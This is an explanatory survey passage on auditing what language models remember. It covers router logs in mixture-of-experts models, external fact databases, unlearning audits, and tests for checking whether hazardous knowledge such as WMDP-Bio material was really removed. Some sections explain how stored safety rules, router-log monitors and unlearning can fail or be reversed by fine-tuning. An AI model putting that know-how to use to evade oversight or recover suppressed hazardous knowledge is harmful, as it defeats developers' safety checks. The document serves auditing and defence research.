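The log has limits. At 48 rows per token, a 1,000-token conversation with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produces 48,000 entries. The model can also read a row without using it, so the auditor needs the gate values too, and unlike the log, those require running the model. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues published, the gates opened at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But their model has eight gates per token, and they showed the ones that best fitted this pattern. They note that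 others showed no interpretable pattern.

The contents of the rows are even harder to read. Han and colleagues found that after rescaling, the numbers in a row (256 of them in DeepSeek's model) look much like random draws from a bell curve. The most frequently read rows share some structure. In the tables for two-token phrases, 16 directions accounted for 10–33% of these rows' content, compared with the 6–10% expected from random vectors. Han and colleagues measured this to compress the tables and did not try to interpret the directions. An auditor can therefore see that a row has changed, but has to prompt the model to learn what the change did.

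A table that matches exact phrases would at least label each row with its phrase. *Memory Grafting* describes such a table for the million most frequent phrases of each length from two to four tokens. Each row is the vector that a separate, already trained model produces for the phrase, and it stays fixed during training. An auditor with that separate model could recompute a row from its phrase to check that nobody had altered it. Rarer phrases, probably including most private individuals' names, still go to hashed rows.

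## Keeping facts in a database outside the weights

People can read the entries in a database of written facts, unlike the rows of a trained memory, so they can find a particular fact and delete it. But an ordinary language model with a database attached learned many of the same facts in training, and those facts remain in its weights after they are deleted from the database.

### Adding retrieval to an ordinary model

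The usual way to attach a database is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. An earlier system, kNN-LM, makes it easier to see what remains after something is deleted from the database, because it calculates the contributions of the database and the model separately.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a text collection and stored one entry for every token. The key is the model's internal vector at that point in the text, and the value is the token that came next. To make a prediction, kNN-LM finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one, gives closer ones more weight, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

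p(next token) = λ · p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

On Wikipedia text, the best value of λ was 0.25. Using the model's own training text as the store lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training.

In one example, a passage about an opera singer breaks off after "Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The neighbours gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624 and the model gave it 0.167. With the neighbours weighted at λ = 0.25, the mixture gives 0.28. If someone deleted every stored entry whose next word is "Carmen", the neighbours' probability would fall to zero, but the mixture would still give 0.75 × 0.167, or about 0.13, which comes from the model and can't be removed by editing the store.

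Deletion works better for text that only the store contains. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a store of about 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. The model was never trained on most of the stored text, so deleting a passage from the store would usually remove it entirely. However, not all of kNN-LM's benefit comes from stored text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of that benefit without retrieval, by combining two of the model's internal representations.

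RETRO, a later system, finds chunks of text similar to the current one and feeds them to the model through an extra attention step. Zhao and colleagues say that retrieval during training reduces memorisation. But RETRO still trains the model to predict every token, including those that state facts, so the weights can store those facts too.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, a system that stores corrections instead of background text. SERAC leaves the original model unchanged and adds a list of edits in plain words, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", along with a classifier and a small second model. The classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the second model answers with the help of the best-matching edit. Otherwise, the original model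 answers.

In a test with ten edits at a time, which included questions that follow from an edit without repeating it, SERAC gave the desired answer 91% of the time, compared with 52% for the next-best method. Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. On the harder related questions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the second model 98.7%. When the classifier misses a relevant edit, the original model answers without using it.

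When Mitchell and colleagues gave the retrieved edit to the original model instead of the second one, the original model produced the desired answer only 28% of the time. A model that has not learned to use retrieved text may ignore it, so retrieval alone doesn't guarantee that an answer comes from the store rather than the weights.

### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start of training. Researchers now call a model of this kind a limited memory language model, or LMLM. To prepare the training text, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o insert database lookups into 1,000 documents. They filtered out poor examples and used the rest to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which then annotated the remaining text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. An annotated sentence looks roughly like this:

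Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, date of birth → 15 August 1769] 15 August 1769.

Training on ordinary text penalises the model for every token it predicts badly. Here the penalty leaves out the value that the database returns:

L = −Σ(tokens outside returned values) log P(token | text so far)

The model therefore learns to write the query but is not trained to predict the reply. When the date appears again in the sentence, the model can copy it from the preceding lookup, so memorising the date would do little to reduce its error. Absorption in gradient routing relies on a similar effect.

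Zhao and colleagues trained four models of 124 to 382 million parameters this way and compared each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. In FactScore, a model writes short biographies, and its score is the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, a model completes factual statements, and an answer counts as correct if the right word is among the first five it writes.

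| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same LMLM with its database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

With its database, the small LMLM came close to a model about 18 times its size, and it did about as well as the ordinary small model on general language tests. RAG was better at some tasks. A 355-million-parameter model given whole Wikipedia passages scored 75.8 on T-REx, against 58.7 for the LMLM of the same size, but it did worse on biographies (20.1 against 23.9).

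### Unlearning by deleting entries

To test unlearning, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns about all the authors and then has to forget some of them, in this case 5%. A statistical test compares its behaviour on the forgotten authors with that of a model that learned only about the others, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as success. TOFU also measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general.

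Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for the authors the model was supposed to forget. The LMLM passed the test and lost none of its other abilities. NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model further, made the model worse at answering other questions.

Passing means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models. TOFU is also an easy case for this design. The authors it describes are invented, so the model can't have learned about them from any other text, and the developer knows exactly which entries to delete. A real person's details may appear in many documents and wordings, and the annotating model may fail to mark some of them.

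### Queries that are vectors

An LMLM's database can hold only facts that can be written as an entity, a relation and a value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. To look up a fact, the model writes a special marker, and its internal vector at that point serves as the query. The software finds the stored vector closest to the query and inserts its attached text, such as a name or a date, and the model then continues writing.

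The training objective has two parts:

L = L(next token, leaving out retrieved text) + 0.25 · L(matching)

The model learns to search through the matching term, which trains it to produce similar vectors for a gap in a document and for a question with the same answer, and different vectors for unrelated questions.

The table shows results for models with 360 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The PopQA questions used here are all about obscure subjects. The second row is for an improved version of the original LMLM.

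| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| LMLM with written queries | 15.6 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM with lookups blocked | 6.0 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

The new queries roughly doubled accuracy on TriviaQA. Most of the remaining errors came from retrieving the wrong text. In a sample of 45 wrong answers to PopQA questions, the model did this in 32, didn't look up the answer in 12, and failed to use a correct result in only one.

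The change makes queries harder to audit. The original LMLM writes its queries in words, so an auditor can read both the query and the reply in a log. Co-LMLM's queries are vectors, which an auditor can't read as text, though the auditor can still read the reply and trace it to a source document.

Deletion also takes more work because Co-LMLM's index has one entry for every marked piece of text, about 240 million for Wikipedia alone. A fact that appears in 50 sentences can have 50 entries, and the developer has to find them all. Feldman and colleagues repeated the TOFU test, and deleting entries again worked without harming other abilities. As in the earlier test, though, they knew in advance which entries to delete.

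Some facts also reach the weights because the annotation misses them, and the main model then learns them like any other text. Feldman and colleagues checked the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles and found that their annotating models missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If the misses were independent, a fact mentioned 50 times would have about a 74% chance of being missed at least once. Well-known facts are therefore more likely to end up in the weights than obscure ones.

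### An audit in three states

A correct answer after deletion could come from the weights or from another entry in the database. TOFU gives a single result for the whole set of forgotten authors, so it can't separate the two. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, did so by asking each question in three states:

- The database is intact and the model can use it.
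- The fact is gone from the database, but the model can still look things up.
- The fact is gone and lookups are off.

They then calculated two scores for each fact:

L = 1 if the answer is right with lookups off, otherwise 0

R = 1 if the answer is right with lookups on and wrong with them off, otherwise 0

L measures what the weights supply, and R measures what the rest of the database supplies.

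When asked for the capital of the United States, a model with an intact database looks up "United States, capital", gets "Washington, D.C." and answers correctly. Raeesi and Roed deleted that entry and any that gave the same fact under other names, but one of their databases also had an entry for "Government of United States, seat of government". With lookups on, the software returned that entry as the closest match, and the model still answered "Washington, D.C.". With lookups off, the model has only its weights. If it then gives any other answer, L is 0 and R is 1, which means the fact survived in the database and not in the weights.

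Another database had no such entry but did have one for the largest city. With that database, the model answered "New York City", so the deletion worked but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Raeesi and Roed audited the released 382-million-parameter LMLM with its own database and 12 small ones they built. The small databases covered countries, politicians and sports, in four versions designed to make deletion fail in different ways. They tested 2,038 facts with six wordings each, for a total of 12,228 deletions.

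| Database | Right with database intact (%) | Right after deletion, lookups on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released database | 46 | 0.7 |
| One plain entry per fact | 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored under alternative names | 33 | 6.2 |
| Similar entries with different answers added | 46 | 7.2 |
| Other entries with the same answer added | 33 | 13.6 |

With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 14 of 12,228 cases (0.11%), none of which involved the released database. Raeesi and Roed conclude that whether a fact is forgotten depends mainly on the person who manages the database. The wording of the question made less difference than the other entries in the database.

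The software was set to return the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query, which probably made deletion look less effective. A system that returned nothing in those cases would give fewer answers after a deletion, although "seat of government" might still be similar enough to "capital" to produce a match.

Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting the target along with every entry within a certain similarity of it, or storing alternative names as pointers to a single record. Deleting by similarity could remove too much, since a search wide enough to match "seat of government" might also match "largest city". Pointers would handle alternative names, but a separate fact that reveals the answer would still have to be deleted separately.

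### How much the audit proves

Many of the deletions tested very little, because the model often couldn't answer even with the database intact. In three of the small databases, it scored almost zero before any deletion, and these databases account for 2,880 of the 12,228 cases. Excluding the one that belongs to the hardest version (last row of the table) raises that version's survival rate from 13.6% to about 21%. In the hardest database about countries, 23% to 46% of answers survived, depending on the wording.

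The 0.11% figure for the weights is also probably too low, because an answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly. The model usually gives just the database value when lookups are on, but with lookups off it tends to write a longer passage, which would count as wrong even if it began with the right answer.

The audit's figures suggest that its exact-match rule missed some correct answers. For one set of prompts about countries, the model's text with lookups off contained on average 18% of the words in the right answer, compared with 3% with lookups on after deletion. Yet L was zero for every fact in that set. The 18% was the highest lookups-off average in the audit, and some of the shared words may be coincidental. Counting answers that appear anywhere in the text would show how many the rule missed.

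The model may also fail without a database for reasons unrelated to what its weights hold. It learned to write a lookup whenever it needs a fact, and the audit's settings made the lookup markers even more likely. Raeesi and Roed do not say whether they changed those settings when they turned lookups off. If they did not, part of the model's answer may have consisted of attempted queries to a database that was no longer there.

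Zhao and colleagues tested a model of the same design and size and got a very different result. With its database off, it still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, about three-quarters of the ordinary model's score. T-REx is a more lenient test, since the right word only has to be among the model's first five guesses. It also includes statements that a model can partly guess, such as one where it has to name an Indian person's profession and the answer is "actor". So 38.5% probably overstates what the weights remember about particular people, just as 0.11% understates it.

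Feldman and colleagues blocked lookups by making it practically impossible for the model to write the marker, which avoids failed queries. Co-LMLM then scored 27.4 on T-REx, against 46.3 for the ordinary model, so its weights seem to hold fewer of those facts. On TriviaQA the gap was only 1.5 points, but the ordinary model scored only 7.5, so there was little knowledge to keep out of the weights. To separate memory from guessing, researchers would need to compare these models with one whose training text never contained the facts.

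Raeesi and Roed did not run a relearning test either, so some of the deleted facts may still be in the weights. Their audit also covers only one small model, and larger models have more room to memorise facts that the annotation misses.

### Combining trained and readable memories

An LMLM has to be trained from scratch. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two already trained models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and leaves their weights unchanged. It adds two trained memories, networks that learned from Wikipedia to imitate the corrections kNN-LM makes. For each token, a small router sets how much the original model and each memory contribute.

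They also added a readable store of questions and answers. When a question arrives, the software finds the closest stored question, and a separate gate decides whether to trust its answer:

p(next token) = (1 − α) · p(model and trained memories) + α · p(stored answer)

The value of α is 0.8 if the gate accepts the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't. At 0.8, the stored answer always gets the highest probability, so the system copies it word for word.

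Lu and colleagues controlled the store with a gate separate from the router, because a router trained while the store is empty learns to ignore it. The store raised scores on three sets of questions by 7.9 to 8.9 points with the separate gate, but by only 0.8 to 1.2 points when the router controlled it.

To test updates, they added 200 facts that each model had got wrong. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.5% to 100% with Llama and 99.5% with Mistral. They also asked 400 questions that the models had already answered correctly, and only one answer changed. The Llama system had correctly given 2017 as the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name*, but after the update it answered "May 11, 2018". The test questions used exactly the stored wording, which made the new facts easy to find, so the result doesn't show how well the system handles paraphrases.

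Removing a fact would be harder, because if someone deletes a stored answer, the system falls back on the original model and the two trained memories, any of which may have learned the same fact from Wikipedia.

### Storing rules instead of facts

A developer could also store a safeguard in a database, such as an instruction to refuse requests for help building a weapon. There is little evidence from these systems on whether that would work. The closest experiment tested SERAC on a chat model with 90 million parameters, using stored edits that described attitudes, such as a positive view of vaccines.

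SERAC scored 0.991 out of 1 on this test and left the model's answers on other topics unchanged. But when Mitchell and colleagues gave the stored instruction to the original chat model instead of SERAC's second model, the score was 0.506, about chance level. The second model had been trained to act on such instructions, so that ability was in its weights, while the store supplied the topic and the attitude.

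Current models follow written instructions far better than that small chat model did, so a stored rule might work without a second model. Even then, the rule would depend on a tendency to follow rules that the model learned in training. Deleting the entry would remove the rule but leave that tendency in place, and keeping the entry would not help if fine-tuning had weakened the tendency.

Rules are also harder to look up than facts. A question about Napoleon's birthday contains the name and the relation that the database needs. A harmful request may not mention weapons, so the system has to work out the request's purpose before it can find the rule about them. SERAC's classifier made mistakes on nearly 15% of the harder factual questions, even though nobody had written them to deceive it.

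The training method behind LMLMs doesn't work for refusals either. It works for facts such as dates because they are short pieces of text that the model can copy from the database. A refusal is a whole reply that has to fit the request, and the model would not learn to write refusals if training left them out of the objective.

A model that can't find a fact may give a wrong answer or none, but a model that can't find a safety rule and has no safeguard in its weights may comply with a dangerous request. An external database may be better suited to rules that change often and do less harm when they fail, such as which products a company's assistant may discuss. An auditor could then read the current rule and check when the model retrieved it.

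## Checking that an edit or removal has worked

An auditor can check that someone has deleted a database entry by searching for it. A model's weights can't be searched this way, so a team that claims to have edited or removed something in them needs experiments to support the claim. The table lists six tests in an order suited to judging another team's work.

| Test | Mistake it can reveal | What the tester needs |
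|---|---|---|
| Ablate the named part | The part runs alongside the behaviour but does not produce it | Weights and test prompts |
| Ablate random parts of equal size | Any damage of that size has the same effect | Weights and test prompts |
| Ask in other wordings and by other routes | The edit covers only the wording the team tested | Answers from the edited model |
| Test neighbouring subjects | The removal took too much or broke the model | Answers from the model before and after |
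| Compare routing before and after | The router avoids experts that still hold the knowledge | Router logs from both versions, and weights to force the old routes |
| Run a relearning test | The model suppresses knowledge that it still has | The delivered weights, some of the removed data and a comparison model |

Someone who can only send questions to the model can test it only by rewording questions and asking about neighbouring subjects, and neither test reliably distinguishes erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge. A developer can run the other tests for an auditor, but the auditor then has to trust that the developer tested the version it released.

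### Ablating the named part

Teams often pick experts by how often the router selects them or how strong their output is. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. They calculated four statistics for each expert in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite: how often it ran, its average gate weight when it did, and the average size and variability of its activations.

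Researchers tested whether statistics about experts could show which ones mattered most to a prediction. At each of 200 positions in a text, they switched off the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then separately the one that ranked lowest. The harm to the prediction did not differ reliably between the two in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. An expert's gate weight on the token at that position did predict the harm, but only in OLMoE's last layer, and the effect was small (0.23 standard deviations).

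Part of the explanation is redundancy. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that were tested, switching off seven of a token's eight experts in one layer raised perplexity by less than 9% on average, compared with 54% in the last layer. These averages come from Wikipedia text and could hide a large effect on something rare, such as refusals. A team that names the experts behind a behaviour should therefore show how that behaviour changes when those experts are switched off.

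A part may still be important even if removing it has little effect, because later layers can make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single layers from a dense 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer could take over some of its work. The late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top word's score also lowered it by less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

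*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect after removing single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This compensation varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from a rescaling step at the end of the model. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.

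There is less evidence for MoE models. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, removed one expert that Qwen3-30B-A3B's router had selected on prompts about religion. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a control expert, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. But when they forced tokens in 16 middle layers through the experts most often used for religious words, those words became about seven times as likely as with random experts.

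Athmaram and colleagues suggest that the other experts may have compensated for the missing one. The forcing also gave each expert an unnaturally high gate weight, about 0.96 compared with about 0.42 for a top expert in normal use. A tester who finds no effect from removing one expert should try removing the whole named set. If the model still has the behaviour then, the deletion has failed, whatever those experts did before.

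### Random parts of the same size

A large effect can mislead too. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) notes that a few "super experts" create extremely large activations and that removing them is catastrophic. Deleting one might well remove the model's refusals and most of its other abilities as well.

Ablating random sets of experts shows how much damage to expect from removing that many experts. The random experts must run on the test prompts. In the experimental model of *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, blocking one expert reduced the probability of time-related words by 34%, while blocking random experts changed nothing. An effect of exactly zero suggests that the random experts were not running, which would make the control very easy to pass. Athmaram and colleagues used stricter controls in their forcing experiment, matching the random experts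 by how often they ran or by the size of their output.

The number of random sets also matters, because a named set that is no different from the others can still cause the largest drop by chance. The probability is one in six with five random sets and one in 20 with 19. REX's random-excision control used five random sets, but the gap between them and the named set was far larger than the variation among them.

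Edits need the same control, because changing the model's answer by editing a location doesn't prove that the location held the answer. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started with 16 of a dense model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because a simple classifier could best tell true from false answers using their outputs. With a standard way of adjusting heads, changing these 16 made the model more truthful than changing 16 random ones. But when they searched for the best possible adjustment, random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them each worked about as well as fine-tuning across the model.

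Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap for facts. They traced 652 facts through the dense model GPT-J with the noise-and-restore method behind ROME, then edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. ROME's average score was at least 96% at every layer they tried except the last.

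So an edit can work even if the team is wrong about where the fact was stored. That may not matter to someone who only wants the new answer, but it is more serious in a removal, because the old knowledge may remain somewhere the team didn't edit. Nobody seems to have repeated Hase and colleagues' comparison fact by fact in an MoE model, but Liang and colleagues' finding that random experts can learn refusals suggests that edits to these models can also work in the wrong place.

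### Other wordings and neighbouring subjects

Standard tests of whether an edit survives rewording are narrow. In CounterFact, as Hase and colleagues describe it, the paraphrases always keep the subject's exact name, so a good generalisation score doesn't show whether the edit works for nicknames, pronouns or other languages. A tester can add these, along with reversed questions ("Which video services does Google own?") and questions that depend on the edited fact. If the model has a database, it can also get the answer from other entries, which is why the three-state audit included tests with lookups on and off.

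The style of the prompt also affects the score before any edit. In the audit by Raeesi and Roed, the average word overlap with the right answer ranged from about 17% to 57% across six prompt styles with the database intact. Each style needs its own score from before the edit, because otherwise a low score caused by a badly chosen style will look like successful forgetting.

Tests on neighbouring subjects show what else the model lost. An overall average can hide these losses. When REX removed cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, the model's MMLU score in computer science fell by 23 points. This lowered the overall score by only about 0.7 points, because computer science makes up just 3% of the questions. Removal can also damage subjects that are less obviously related. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports that the same removal in Gemma 4 lowered MMLU by 2.4 points, but cut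 the score in school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later fine-tuning restored most of that loss.

These tests also reveal broader damage to a model. In the same paper, gradient ascent lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio to 25.0%, the level of guessing, but the model also scored just 28.1% on MMLU and solved none of the mathematics problems.

### What a multiple-choice score can prove

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each. After excision and cleanup, Qwen3.5 scored 32.4%. The standard error, which measures how much a score would vary with a different sample of similar questions, is

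√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.324 × 0.676 / 1,273) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 29.8% to 35.0%, so the score is clearly above 25%. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would need to know about 10% of them, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 is roughly 0.325. That would be around 126 questions.

A model can score above 25%, the level expected from random guessing on four-option questions, without hazardous knowledge, because general biology can help it rule out implausible options. Even a model trained on filtered data might beat random guessing, so the best comparison is with such a model, when one exists.

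A score of exactly 25% would not prove that the knowledge is absent either. Its interval would reach about 27.4%, which is compatible with the model having retained about 40 of the answers. More questions would narrow the interval but would not solve the larger problem, which is that the score depends on the model's answers rather than its knowledge. A model that always picked option A would score about 25% if the right answers were spread evenly, even if it could explain every right answer when asked differently. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, and each REX setting had only one run.

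### Comparing the routing

Unlearning can work only by changing which experts the router selects, so the tester should compare the selected experts before and after the change, using the routing similarity measure that Gu and colleagues applied to edits. It helps to compare them separately for ordinary text and for text about the removed subject.

Low similarity to the original model's routing on ordinary text is a warning of side effects. Low similarity is harder to interpret on text about the removed subject. For example, a model that never learned virology might well route virology papers differently from the original, so a change in routing there does not in itself mean the removal failed.

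The tester can learn more by forcing the changed model to use the experts it used before the change. If the old answers return, those experts still held usable knowledge. Zhu and colleagues report that this method recovered 11% of the knowledge after ordinary unlearning and 3% after unlearning with GRIP. The tester needs the model's weights, because an ordinary user of a hosted model can't choose the experts. The check also misses knowledge stored in attention and shared experts.

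### Router logs as a record

A developer could log the router's choices as a record of what the model did, but the log would be large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selects 366 experts per token, so a 1,000-token conversation produces 366,000 entries, not counting the gate weights.

The log shows which experts ran, but Engmann and colleagues' results suggest that many of them made little difference to the output. Large changes in routing can also leave the text almost unchanged. When Athmaram and colleagues forced neutral prompts through the experts for religion, religious words' share of the probability rose from about 0.1% to 0.8%, but the model wrote much the same text as before. By contrast, forcing a colon in Python code through the experts for clock times raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%. An auditor who saw only the two logs would have trouble telling which intervention had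 changed the text.

The reverse can happen too, since training can change an expert's weights without changing when it runs. A log is better suited to narrow questions, such as whether an expert that should be off for some users ever ran for them, or whether added safety experts ran on a particular request. An auditor who has the weights can check that the log is genuine by rerunning the text, but one who doesn't has to trust the developer. The check has to allow for tiny numerical differences between runs, which sometimes change which expert is chosen when the scores are close.

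Logs might also help to flag harmful requests. The routing studies of refusals compared averages over groups of prompts, which doesn't show that a single request can be classified, so any proposed detector should be published with its error rates. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. The detector could still help to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

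### Trying to bring the knowledge back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

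I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer. I is the mutual information, which is zero when the weights reveal nothing about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they estimated it with the stricter kind of relearning test. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, applied unlearning to all of them, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths and asked about the rest. They then calculated

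recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For facts that Llama 3 8B learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as the unlearning left the model's other abilities largely intact.

Guessing inflates the recovery rate when the questions are multiple choice. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model scores 53%, a recovery rate of 53/60, or 88%. With four options per question, a model that only guesses would score 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. Subtracting 25 points from every score first lowers the unlearned model's rate to 28/35, or 80%, and the guessing model's rate to zero.

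Deeb and Roger also found that facts taught in a separate round of fine-tuning were harder to recover than facts from pretraining. Tests such as TOFU, which first teach a model about invented people, may therefore make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

The MoE results in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* show the same pattern, and not only for RMU. A method that raises the error on hazardous text while protecting general text lowered Gemma 4's WMDP-Bio score to 28.6%, but later fine-tuning brought it back to 77.4%. Testing only before the fine-tuning would have suggested that the removal was nearly complete.

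A relearning test can prove that a removal failed but can't fully prove that it succeeded, because a longer or better attempt might still recover the knowledge. Some methods are designed to slow down fine-tuning, which can look like erasure. Fine-tuning a filtered model in the same way, as in the GRAM study, provides a useful comparison.

The test should start from the version of the model that people will receive, since REX's results depended heavily on whether the removable experts were attached during fine-tuning. If the model stays on the developer's servers, an auditor could run the test through a fine-tuning service without receiving the weights. The auditor would still need some of the removed material, which may be harder to get than access to the model when the subject is hazardous.
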